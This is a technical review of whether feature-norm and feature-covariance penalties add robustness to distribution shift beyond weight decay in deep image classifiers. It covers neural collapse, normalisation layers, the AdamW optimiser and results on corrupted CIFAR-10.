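# Feature-norm and feature-covariance penalties in deep classifiers: do they improve robustness to distribution shift beyond weight decay?

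## What are these penalties, and what counts as robustness?

A deep classifier is a neural network that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns from labelled examples and often does worse on inputs that differ from them, like street scenes in fog or hospital scans from a different make of scanner. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from anywhere else are out-of-distribution (OOD).

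One way to try to make a classifier more robust with little extra compute is to add a penalty to the training loss. The most common penalty, weight decay, shrinks every weight in the network a little at each training step. Feature-norm and feature-covariance penalties act instead on the feature vector, the list of numbers that the network computes from an input just before it picks a class. A norm penalty keeps this vector short, while a covariance penalty reduces how much its coordinates vary together. Most classifiers are already trained with weight decay, so the useful question is whether either penalty adds robustness beyond it.

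### Features, head and logits

A deep classifier has two parts. The layers up to and including the last hidden layer turn the input x into a feature vector h with H coordinates, which some papers call the embedding or the penultimate activation. The head is a matrix W with one row per class, and it turns h into the logits z = Wh, one score per class. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives a probability for every class. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

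Training compares those probabilities with the correct class y through the cross-entropy loss:

L = −log( e^(z_y) / Σ_k e^(z_k) )

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises the average of this loss over the training set, with no special term for robustness. It is the baseline in almost every comparison, but it is rarely trained without a penalty. For example, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) trains its ERM baseline with an L2 penalty coefficient of 0.0001, the default for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network.

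### The penalties side by side

| Penalty | Term added to the loss | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| L2 on the weights | λ Σ θ², summed over every weight θ | the parameters, whatever the data |
| Embedding L2 | λ (1/H) × mean of ‖h‖² | the length of the feature vector |
| Covariance penalty | λ (1/2) Σ C_ij², summed over i ≠ j | pairs of feature coordinates that vary together |

λ sets the strength of each penalty. C is the feature covariance matrix, whose entry C_ij is the average of (h_i − μ_i)(h_j − μ_j) over a batch of N examples, where μ_i is the batch mean of coordinate i. The L2 penalty in the top row is equivalent to weight decay under plain stochastic gradient descent, but not under the Adam optimiser.

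Embedding L2 comes from Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *Deconstructing the Regularization of BatchNorm*. They paired it with functional L2, which penalises the mean squared size of the logits Wh instead of the features. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) introduced the covariance penalty as DeCov in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*. They left out the diagonal of C, which holds the variance of each coordinate, because they saw no reason to force the coordinates into a small range.

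The covariance penalty depends on the scale of the features even though it leaves out the diagonal. Halving every feature divides each covariance by 4 and the penalty by 16, but leaves the correlations between coordinates unchanged. A network can therefore lower the penalty just by shrinking h, and Cogswell and colleagues acknowledge that setting all the weights into h to zero minimises it. *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning* (Zhu, Evtimova and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with VCReg, which adds a term that penalises every coordinate whose standard deviation is below 1. If all H coordinates meet that target, the mean squared feature norm is at least about H, whereas embedding L2 pushes it towards zero. The norm penalty and this form of the covariance penalty therefore push feature size in opposite directions, so a result for one is little evidence about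 the other.

Unlike L2 on the weights, both feature penalties depend on the data. Their gradients also pass back through every layer that helps compute h, so the penalties constrain more than the last layer.

### Why anyone expected them to help

The case for limiting the norm starts from a quirk of cross-entropy. Define the margin m as the correct logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the others. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, write the loss in terms of it:

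L = log(1 + e^(−m))

This loss keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero. In a two-class problem, an example that the network already classifies correctly with a margin of 2 has a loss of 0.127. Doubling all the logits reduces the loss to 0.018, and doubling them again reduces it to 0.0003, without changing any prediction.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear classifier can separate the classes, no finite weight vector minimises the loss, and the weight vector grows without limit under gradient descent. Its length grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, while its direction converges. Deep networks show something similar. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic and found that, once training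 accuracy reached 100%, the updates lined up closely with the direction that only scales up the logits. Logit size also depends on the loss. In the small networks of *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), cross-entropy training gave logit vectors about fifteen times as long as squared-error training did.

Weight decay already limits this. In the small transformers that Barron and colleagues trained, also on modular arithmetic, margins levelled off at around 18 with weight decay and kept climbing without it. The logits are a product of W and h, and Dauphin and Cubuk note that their average size is at most half the squared norm of W plus half the mean squared norm of h. Weight decay acts on W directly but affects h only through the weights of all the earlier layers. In image networks without normalisation layers, Dauphin and Cubuk saw the feature norm grow throughout training even with a tuned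 L2 penalty on the weights, and a direct penalty on h stops that growth.

None of this yet gives a reason to expect better accuracy under shift. Multiplying h by a constant never changes which logit is largest, so shortening the feature vector does not by itself improve accuracy. The penalty has to change *which* features the network learns. It could plausibly do this through the gradient from each example, which shrinks roughly as e^(−m). Once an easy cue has produced large margins, little gradient remains for learning a second cue, and holding the logits down delays this. Experiments have to test whether the network then learns features that stay predictive under shift.

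The covariance penalty is meant to reduce redundancy among features. Cross-entropy depends on h only through Wh. If two coordinates are exact copies, replacing them with one coordinate and summing their columns of W leaves the loss unchanged, so cross-entropy does not discourage copies. But if twenty coordinates of a bird classifier all respond to water in the background, all twenty fail together on a photograph of a duck in a field. A covariance penalty increases the loss when coordinates are copies, which may lead some of them to respond to the beak or the feet instead.

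Cogswell and colleagues aimed only to reduce overfitting on ordinary test data. When they trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, adding data and using dropout (switching off random units during training) each reduced both the covariance of the hidden activations and the gap between training and validation accuracy. They designed the penalty to test whether lowering the covariance would itself narrow the gap. Even if it does, the penalty may not help under distribution shift, because two uncorrelated features can both be useless in a new setting.

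### Normalisation layers

Many networks already use batch or layer normalisation, which controls the size of activations but does not remove correlations between their coordinates. Batch normalisation subtracts each coordinate's mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. Layer normalisation standardises across the coordinates of a single example, so its output does not depend on the rest of the batch.

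With either layer, the gain and shift set the scale of the output, regardless of the scale of the input. A network with batch normalisation just before its features therefore already controls their norm, and weight decay on the gain and shift tightens that control. Rescaling the weights that feed a normalisation layer leaves its output unchanged, and *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) argues that L2 on such weights alters only the effective learning rate. A feature-norm penalty thus adds much more control over the norm in a network without normalisation than in one with it.

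### Five things that papers call OOD

The label "OOD" is used for very different measurements. Robustness here means a trained classifier's accuracy on changed inputs when it keeps its original head and classes. It can be tested with corrupted or re-collected images, unseen domains, or changed spurious correlations. Results on transfer to new classes and detection of unfamiliar inputs count only as indirect evidence, because they don't measure this accuracy.

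Corrupted images are the simplest case. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes, and used software to apply 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, each at five severities. CIFAR-10-C is a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, corrupted in the same way. The usual score on CIFAR-10-C is accuracy averaged over all corruptions and severities. Dauphin and Cubuk trained a wide residual network with batch normalisation that scored 96.1% on clean CIFAR-10 and 82.8% on the corrupted version. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* that every corrupted image has a clean original to compare it with. Test sets of new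 photographs collected for the same classes belong in this category too, but they have no such originals.

A classifier that improves on clean images will often improve on corrupted ones too, so its average error on corrupted images can fall even if it degrades no more gracefully. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also defined a relative error, which subtracts the clean error first. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error on ImageNet fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, yet they found negligible change in relative robustness. A penalty that raises clean and corrupted accuracy by the same half a point has improved the classifier but done little for its robustness to the shift.

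*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite that measures accuracy on unseen domains. Each of its seven datasets shows the same classes in several styles or settings. PACS, for instance, has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The experimenter trains on all but one of a dataset's domains, measures accuracy on the one left out, repeats this for every domain, and averages the results. Later papers often report only five of the datasets, as *Model Ratatouille* (2022) does, and omit the two built from handwritten digits.

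Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that plain ERM, with a modern network and careful tuning, matched or beat the specialised methods. On PACS, ERM averaged 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier result they list. It reached 97.8% on photographs and 78.0% on cartoons. They trained 45,900 networks for the study, and they insisted that a method must come with a rule for choosing its settings without looking at the test domain. This requirement also applies to any penalty with a free λ.

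When a spurious correlation changes, the images may look ordinary, but a cue that predicted the label in training no longer does. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to isolate this problem by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, so that bird and background usually match in training. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handles worst. Their ERM network fitted every training image, but reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Some of the dataset's labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a version with corrected labels.

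Zhu and colleagues tested new-class transfer by training networks on ImageNet, freezing the features, and replacing the head with a new linear layer fitted to each of several other datasets, including Cars and Flowers. Papers call this linear probing, and the metric is the new layer's accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 43.6% on Cars and 77.1% on Flowers. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) calls scores of this kind "OOD generalization", so a reader who sees only an abstract can easily mistake them for robustness. But the new head learns from labelled examples of the new classes, whereas a classifier tested in fog gets no labelled foggy examples. Features that record both a bird's shape and its background may work well with a new head even if the original head still relies on the background.

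Tests of unfamiliar-input detection measure how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the largest softmax probability as that score. A common test pairs CIFAR-10 with SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The metric, AUROC, is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a higher score than a random SVHN image, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) lists published results for this pair, with plain softmax confidence achieving between 89.9% and 91.8%. Accuracy has no meaning for the SVHN images because none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes is correct for a house number. AUROC depends only on how the images rank by confidence, and a penalty on features or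 logits can change that ranking without changing any predicted class.

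## What does weight decay already do to the features?

Weight decay affects the features only through the weights that compute them, but it can still produce much of the effect of a feature penalty. In a simplified model, its effect is almost the same as that of a feature-norm penalty, but in real networks the similarity depends on depth, normalisation layers and the optimiser.

### If the features were free variables

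Let F be the matrix whose columns are the feature vectors of all N training examples. The logits for the whole training set are Z = WF, with one row per class and one column per example. In a real network, F depends on the weights of the earlier layers. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) drop this dependence and let the optimiser choose every entry of F directly, arguing that a large enough network can produce almost any features for its training examples. They put L2 penalties on W and F instead of the usual penalty on all the weights.

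Now hold the logits Z fixed and ask how cheaply W and F can produce them, if the cost is

½ (‖W‖² + ‖F‖²)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The lowest possible cost is the nuclear norm ‖Z‖\*, the sum of the singular values of Z. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix stretches one of its principal directions, and the number of non-zero singular values is the rank. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, give a short proof. Write Z = USVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix S holds the singular values and U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1. Then

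‖Z‖\* = trace(UᵀWFV) ≤ ‖W‖ ‖F‖ ≤ ½ (‖W‖² + ‖F‖²)

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because the geometric mean of two numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean. Both are equalities when W = U√S and F = √S Vᵀ.

Suppose Z has a single non-zero singular value, 4. Balanced factors have ‖W‖ = ‖F‖ = 2 and an L2 penalty of ½(4 + 4) = 4. Doubling F and halving W leaves every logit unchanged but raises the penalty to ½(16 + 1) = 8.5. An L2 penalty on both factors therefore already stops the features from growing while the head shrinks to compensate.

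Training reaches this balance by itself. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Z, and λ the strength of both penalties. At a stationary point, GFᵀ = −λW and WᵀG = −λF. Multiplying the first equation by Wᵀ on the left and the second by Fᵀ on the right makes their left-hand sides identical, so WᵀW = FFᵀ and the two norms are equal. Kobayashi and colleagues also proved that, with very small steps and bounded factors, the gap between the L2 penalty and the nuclear norm closes exponentially fast. The L2 penalty therefore starts to push the nuclear norm down long before training ends.

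A nuclear-norm penalty lowers the rank because it subtracts the same amount from every singular value. Kobayashi and colleagues solved the case of a two-layer linear network with squared error and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. A singular value s in the target becomes s − λ, or zero if s is below λ. With target values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and λ = 0.5, the network learns 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The same L2 penalty on a single, unfactored matrix would divide all five by 1.5 and leave the rank at five. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) therefore replaces the squared penalty on each weight matrix with its nuclear norm, to make each matrix easier to compress.

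Zhu, Ding and colleagues derived the solution that minimizes the penalized cross-entropy loss when there are K equally large classes and at least K feature coordinates. All examples of a class share one feature vector, the K class vectors have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible, and each row of W is parallel to the vector of its class. Researchers call this arrangement neural collapse. The K class vectors sum to zero, so they span only K − 1 directions. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, that is nine directions out of 512.

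The L2 penalty does not depend on whether feature coordinates are correlated. In the example with singular value 4, we can replace the one active coordinate with two exact copies, each divided by √2, and do the same with the matching column of W. The logits do not change, and both squared norms and the penalty are still 4. Any rotation of the feature space, with the opposite rotation in the head, can change the covariances but does not change the penalty. In this model, weight decay therefore has much of the effect of a feature-norm penalty but does not decorrelate the features.

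It is also compatible with plain decorrelation, since a rotation can align the K − 1 directions with K − 1 coordinates and leave the other coordinates at zero. VCReg's variance term works against it, because uncorrelated coordinates that all have a standard deviation of at least 1 must use every direction, which is the opposite of what the L2 penalty rewards.

### How a network can escape a penalty on the features

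When the two penalties have separate strengths, λ_W/2 on ‖W‖² and λ_F/2 on ‖F‖², the lowest total penalty for logits Z becomes √(λ_W λ_F) ‖Z‖\*. *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (2023) uses this form in its proofs. If λ_W is zero, the lowest total penalty is zero for any logits.

In the example, with λ_F = 1 and no penalty on the head, the penalty on the balanced factors is ½ × 4 = 2. Dividing F by 10 and multiplying W by 10 reduces the penalty to 0.02 without changing any logit, margin or prediction. A feature-norm penalty can therefore affect predictions only if something also limits the head, such as decay on W, a fixed head or a direct penalty on the logits.

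Even with decay on the head, the formula implies that a feature-norm penalty adds little. Only the product λ_W λ_F affects the logits, so raising λ_F fourfold has the same effect on them as raising λ_W fourfold. Accuracy depends only on the logits, so it would also be the same either way. The two changes differ in how they divide the scale between W and F. At the optimum λ_W‖W‖² = λ_F‖F‖², so a stronger feature penalty gives shorter features and a larger head, and stronger head decay does the reverse. If embedding L2 beats well-tuned weight decay in practice, the reason must be something this model omits.

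Zhu, Ding and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without data augmentation, using either ordinary weight decay on all the weights or penalties on only the features and the head. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 78.42% with weight decay and 77.92% with the feature and head penalties. On MNIST, it was 99.60% and 99.57%. They had not tuned the feature version extensively, so its small deficit means little, but the results don't suggest an advantage either. They did not test shifted images.

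The model also omits how the network computes features from images, which matters most for robustness. The optimal F depends on the labels and not on the images, so it is the same whether a bird classifier computes its features from the bird or from the water behind it. When Zhu, Ding and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, large enough networks memorised the labels, and their features collapsed just as they did with the true labels. They also found that three optimisers all produced collapsed features but notably different test accuracy. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) cautions that penalising free features still differs from weight decay.

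### Depth weakens the control over scale

The features of a real network come from several layers of weights, and decay acts on all of them. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) proves that in a linear network with two weight matrices, decay on both is equivalent to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, which maps inputs to logits. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) gives the general rule for L matrices, where decay penalises the sum of the product's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L.

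Weight decay gives deeper linear networks a stronger bias towards few directions. For example, compare a map with one nonzero singular value of 4 to a map with two nonzero singular values of 2. With a single matrix, their penalties are 16 and 8, so the map with two directions has the smaller penalty. With two matrices, both maps have a penalty of 4 per matrix. With four matrices, the penalties are 2 and 2.83 per matrix, so the map with one direction has the smaller penalty.

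However, weight decay controls scale less tightly in deeper networks. Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from the fact that doubling the input to a ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubles its output. Multiplying one layer's weights by some positive factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. Training can lower the decay penalty by rescaling layers this way until they all have equal norms. If one layer's norm then doubles, further rescaling spreads the increase over all the layers. The overall weight norm rises by a factor of 1.41 in a network with two layers, but only 1.04 in one with sixteen.

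A small increase in the weights can greatly increase the feature norm. Ignoring biases, a sixteen-layer ReLU network can double all its logits by scaling up each layer's weights by 4.4%. This raises the weight decay penalty by 9% but the feature norm by 92%.

Weight decay limits margins, because the reduction in cross-entropy from larger logits shrinks exponentially as the logits grow, and even a weak penalty eventually outweighs it. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that weight decay is ineffective in deep networks is therefore too strong for margins, but their argument fits the growth in feature norm that Dauphin and Cubuk saw in networks without normalisation.

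To close this loophole, Liu and colleagues penalised the product of the layer norms, which does not change when scale moves between layers, and added a term that encourages sparse weights. They tested the method against adversarial attacks, which compute tiny pixel changes that make a network err. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of a variant of the 16-layer VGG network from 90.7% to 91.1% on clean images and from 13.1% to 16.2% under a strong attack. It also slightly improved a wide residual network under the same attack, but lowered that network's accuracy from 21.3% to 16.7% when the attack was limited to smaller changes. The method therefore gave no consistent gain, and these attacks are a different test from distribution shifts such as fog or data from a new hospital.

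### Decay before and after a normalisation layer

The free-feature calculation does not hold for weights w that feed a normalisation layer, since their scale affects only the effective learning rate. Doubling w halves its gradient, because a change of a given size in w is now half as large relative to w. A plain SGD step is then half as long while w is twice as long, so the direction of w changes only a quarter as fast. Weight decay keeps the norm of w small, so its direction continues to change during training.

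*From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) shows that in a single step with learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, weight decay affects the direction of the weights only by enlarging the gradient step by a factor of 1/(1 − ηλ). For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 the increase is only 0.005%, so decay has to act mainly through the norm, over thousands of steps. *Position* (2025), a paper on measures of generalisation, proves that training a fully scale-invariant network with a constant learning rate and decay is exactly equivalent to training it with a rising learning rate and less decay. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) concludes that decay on scale-invariant weights does not directly penalise the complexity of the function.

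Experiments support this. Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2020), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, trained three image networks without weight decay and rescaled the weights after every epoch to match the norm of a network trained with it. This roughly reproduced the accuracy of the networks trained with decay. They also confirmed an earlier finding that applying decay for about the first quarter of training works nearly as well as applying it throughout, which they attributed to the weight norm growing mainly at the start.

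Decay on the gain γ and shift β of the last normalisation layer does limit the features, and Dauphin and Cubuk calculated how strongly for batch normalisation. Standardised coordinates have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so after the gain and shift the mean square of coordinate i is γ_i² + β_i². Their networks then apply the Swish activation, which multiplies x by the logistic function of ρx. When ρ is close to 0 this is roughly x/2, and halving a number quarters its square:

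mean of ‖h‖² ≈ ¼ (‖γ‖² + ‖β‖²)

Decaying γ and β with strength λ is therefore approximately a penalty of strength 4λ on the mean squared feature norm. (The main text of the paper prints λ/4, but the derivation in its appendix gives 4λ.)

The approximation holds only if batch normalisation comes immediately before the final activation and that activation is nearly linear. It fails with ReLU because a strongly negative β_i sets the coordinate to zero for almost every input, so the coordinate adds almost nothing to the feature norm even though β_i² is large. Residual networks also average the features over image positions after the last activation. Averaging can only lower the mean square, so the formula then gives an upper limit. Some training recipes exempt γ and β from decay, which removes the effect.

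Decay on γ and β limits the average feature norm on the training distribution, but the norm on shifted inputs can still be much larger. At test time, batch normalisation uses means and variances stored from training. A blurred or noisy image may not match them, so its standardised coordinates can have a variance much larger or smaller than 1. Embedding L2 has the same limitation because it also averages over training examples. However, the experimenter can set its strength separately from the decay on the other weights, and Dauphin and Cubuk found that this helped clean accuracy even in a network with batch normalisation.

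Layer normalisation is stricter because it standardises each input separately. Before the gain and shift are applied, a vector with H coordinates always has squared length H. If the features are the direct output of a layer normalisation with equal gains g and no shift, their norm is g√H for every image, clear or foggy. A feature-norm penalty is then equivalent to weight decay on g. Unequal gains let the norm vary somewhat between inputs, but the gains and shifts still limit it.

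Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, points out that most layers in the Llama 3 language models are not directly followed by normalisation, so rescaling their weights does change the output. Chou also doubts that decay works by balancing how fast the weights of different layers rotate. If it did, training should have been disturbed when Chou cancelled the effect on the weight norm of the part of each update perpendicular to the weights. In a small vision transformer on ImageNet, this lowered accuracy only slightly, from 77.45% to 77.15%.

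### L2 and decoupled decay under Adam

Under plain SGD, an L2 penalty matches weight decay when its coefficient equals the decay rate per step divided by the learning rate. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) explained in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* why no coefficient achieves this under Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient, including the part from the L2 penalty, by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If two weights both equal 1 but have typical gradients of 10 and 0.1, the same L2 penalty shrinks the first about a hundred times less than the second. Their variant, AdamW, applies the decay outside this division, so both weights shrink by the same fraction.

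Loshchilov and Hutter reported that AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the loss gradient, gave a 15% relative improvement in test error over Adam with L2 on image classification. In language and reinforcement-learning tasks, Bjorck and colleagues found that AdamW was easier to tune but no better than a well-tuned L2 penalty. They traced the difficulty with L2 to Adam's running averages, where the penalty's gradient can outweigh that of the actual objective. A feature penalty has to be part of the loss, so its gradient enters the same averages and can't be separated as AdamW separates weight decay. Its best strength is therefore likely to depend on the optimiser as well as the network.

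Decoupling also changes the geometry of the last layer. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 3,900 training runs, mainly with two small convolutional networks on three simple image datasets. Adam with L2 typically led to neural collapse, but AdamW did not, even with decay several orders of magnitude stronger. In one comparison on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the mismatch between the rows of W and the class means was 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW, where 0 is a perfect match. These results correct the earlier conclusion of Zhu, Ding and colleagues that collapse does not depend on the optimiser, which they based on tests of SGD, Adam and a second-order method, but not AdamW.

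The balance between head and features therefore does not carry over to AdamW, the optimiser used for many modern transformers. In the best AdamW run, the examples of each class still clustered as tightly as under SGD, and only the match between the features and the head was poor.

Zhao and colleagues then held the total decay at 0.0005 and gradually shifted it from the decoupled to the L2 form. The features and head moved steadily closer to collapse, while validation accuracy hardly changed. Feature geometry can therefore change a lot with little effect on even in-distribution accuracy, so showing that a penalty reshapes the features is weak evidence that it will make a classifier more robust.

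### Why weight decay works at all

In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) argue that the oldest explanation of weight decay, that small weights make for simpler functions, is not why it helps deep networks. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same decay but different initial learning rates, and lowered every learning rate to the same small value halfway through. The runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and so the same L2-penalised loss, but those with large initial learning rates had the lowest test error.

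D'Angelo and colleagues start their explanation from the noise in SGD, which comes from computing each gradient on a small random batch. This noise shrinks as the training loss approaches zero. Weight decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps the cross-entropy from approaching zero, so the noise persists. They conjecture that persistent noise acts like a penalty on how sharply the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. In their runs on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, this sensitivity fell steadily as the product of learning rate and decay rose, and test error was lowest at an intermediate value of the product. They don't prove the conjecture, but their experiments show that the final weight norm can't be the full explanation.

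They found a different benefit in language models trained for about one pass over their data. A 124-million-parameter model trained without decay followed the same loss curve as one with decay once they adjusted its learning rate to match the effective learning rate of the run with decay. This worked only in full numerical precision. At the lower precision common in practice, the run without decay diverged. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) similarly treats decay as controlling the size of updates relative to the weights, and therefore how fast the features change.

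Weight decay can act as an explicit penalty, although D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that it is never useful as one. Kobayashi and colleagues studied attention layers, the parts of a transformer that combine information across positions, where two weight matrices multiply each other directly. Decay substantially reduced the rank of these products, as the nuclear-norm argument predicts, even when it was decoupled. In language models, the lower rank could hurt performance.

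If the noise explanation is right, a feature-norm penalty could help in the same way as weight decay. Limiting h while decay limits W also keeps the cross-entropy from falling to zero, which sustains the noise. The penalty should then help less once the learning rate and decay are well tuned, so an improvement over a poorly tuned baseline could be one that tuning weight decay would also have produced. This is an inference, and D'Angelo and colleagues measured only ordinary test error.

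### What is left for a feature penalty to do

How much a feature penalty can add beyond weight decay depends mostly on the operation just before the features. The table applies to the case where weight decay also covers the head and any gain and shift parameters.

| Layer before the features | What weight decay controls | What a feature-norm penalty would add | What a covariance penalty would add |
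|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | The combined scale of all layers, but only loosely in a deep network | A direct limit on the feature norm | A cost on correlated coordinates, partly avoidable by shrinking h |
| Batch normalisation | The average feature norm, through the last gain and shift; the effective learning rate of the weights before each normalisation layer | A separately adjustable strength, and extra pressure on training examples with unusually long features | A cost on correlated coordinates, partly avoidable by shrinking the gain |
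| Layer normalisation | The feature norm on every input, through the last gain and shift | Very little beyond stronger decay on the gain and shift | A cost on correlated coordinates, partly avoidable by shrinking the gain |

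## Does limiting the feature norm improve accuracy under shift?

The best evidence that a feature-norm penalty improves accuracy under shift comes from a network without normalisation layers, where the penalty should help most beyond weight decay. In that network, it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.3 percentage points over tuned weight decay. Tests on other networks and shifts found smaller gains, no gain, or gains with another plausible cause. Much of the research on feature norms measured only clean accuracy or the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

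### Soft penalties and hard normalisation

Embedding L2 is a soft penalty, because it makes long features costly but does not forbid them. For one example, the gradient of λ‖h‖²/H with respect to h is

2λh / H

A gradient step therefore pulls h straight towards the origin and shrinks every coordinate by the same fraction. The cross-entropy loss has the gradient Wᵀ(p − y), where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If h could move freely under a given head, training would stop where the two gradients cancel:

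h = (H / 2λ) Wᵀ(y − p)

If the prediction approached certainty, y − p would go to zero and h would have to as well, which would make the prediction uncertain. The penalty therefore keeps the probability of the correct class below 1, so even easy examples still contribute some gradient.

Functional L2, also called spectral decoupling, penalises λ‖Wh‖²/K, where K is the number of classes. Its gradient with respect to h is (2λ/K)WᵀWh, so the penalty doesn't act on any part of h that does not affect the logits. It also has a gradient with respect to W, and a network can't avoid the penalty by shrinking h and enlarging the head.

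Hard normalisation replaces h with s·h/‖h‖ before the head, which puts every feature vector on a sphere of radius s. The radius limits the logits. For example, with ten equally common classes and head rows of length 1, the highest probability the network can give the correct class for all ten classes at once is 25% when s = 1 and 99.99% when s = 10. If s is small, the head has to grow before the network can fit its training labels confidently.

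Hard normalisation does not shorten the raw vector h. Since rescaling h leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient has no component along h:

∂L/∂h = (s/‖h‖) (g − (g·ĥ)ĥ)

Here g is the gradient with respect to the normalised vector, and ĥ is h divided by its length. A step at right angles to h makes h longer. For example, if h has length 10 and the step has length 1, the new length is about 10.05. Without weight decay, the raw norm can therefore keep growing while the head always receives vectors of length s.

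Unlike embedding L2, hard normalisation also fixes the feature norm on shifted inputs, but either method can improve accuracy only by changing what the network learns.

### Embedding L2 on corrupted images

Dauphin and Cubuk tested the soft penalties on Wide-ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer residual network with ten times the usual number of channels. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with random flips and crops. For the versions without batch normalisation, they set the initial weights with Fixup, which keeps deep residual networks stable. They chose the penalty strengths λ on 5,000 held-out training images, so the corrupted test images did not influence the choice. The standardising loss in the table penalises coordinates in the intermediate layers when their mean departs from 0 or their variance departs from 1.

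| Network | Clean CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | 94.9 | 82.8 | 12.1 |
| Batch normalisation | 96.1 | 82.8 | 13.3 |
| No batch normalisation, standardising loss | 95.0 | 83.4 | 11.6 |
| No batch normalisation, functional L2 (λ = 1) | 95.5 | 84.1 | 11.4 |
| No batch normalisation, embedding L2 (λ = 0.5) | 95.5 | 84.1 | 11.4 |

The baseline already had a well-tuned L2 penalty on its weights, so the 1.3-point gain on corrupted images is in addition to any gain from weight decay. This gain is also much larger than the reported uncertainties of 0.1 to 0.3 points.

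Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on corrupted images and 0.6 points on clean ones, so the drop from clean to corrupted images shrank by 0.7 points. However, the penalty removed 12% of the errors on clean images and only 8% of those on corrupted ones. The network became more accurate under this shift, but whether it also became less sensitive to the shift depends on whether the improvement is measured in points or as a share of errors.

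Batch normalisation gave a larger gain on clean images, 1.2 points, but no gain on corrupted images. Dauphin and Cubuk infer from the standardising loss result that standardising the intermediate layers may help robustness, while other effects of batch normalisation harm it more. One possible cause of the harm is a mismatch between the statistics that batch normalisation stores and those of corrupted images. A norm penalty doesn't rely on stored statistics, which might explain why it did better on corrupted images.

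The study's most important omission is a network with both batch normalisation and the penalty. Most residual networks have batch normalisation, and weight decay on its gain and shift parameters already acts roughly like embedding L2. If the stored statistics cause the damage, a penalty at the last layer would not repair it, but if the penalty helps by changing which features the network learns, some of the benefit could remain. The results in the table can't distinguish these possibilities, and they don't include the accuracy of a standard ResNet with embedding L2 on corrupted images.

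Dauphin and Cubuk also report only the average over all corruptions, which doesn't show whether the gain is spread over noise, blur, weather and digital distortions or confined to a few kinds of noise. A confined gain would be less useful. The best learning rate was 0.1 with batch normalisation and 0.2 with functional L2, and they don't give the best value for the unpenalised baseline. Part of the gain could therefore come from the penalty allowing a higher learning rate, rather than directly from shorter features.

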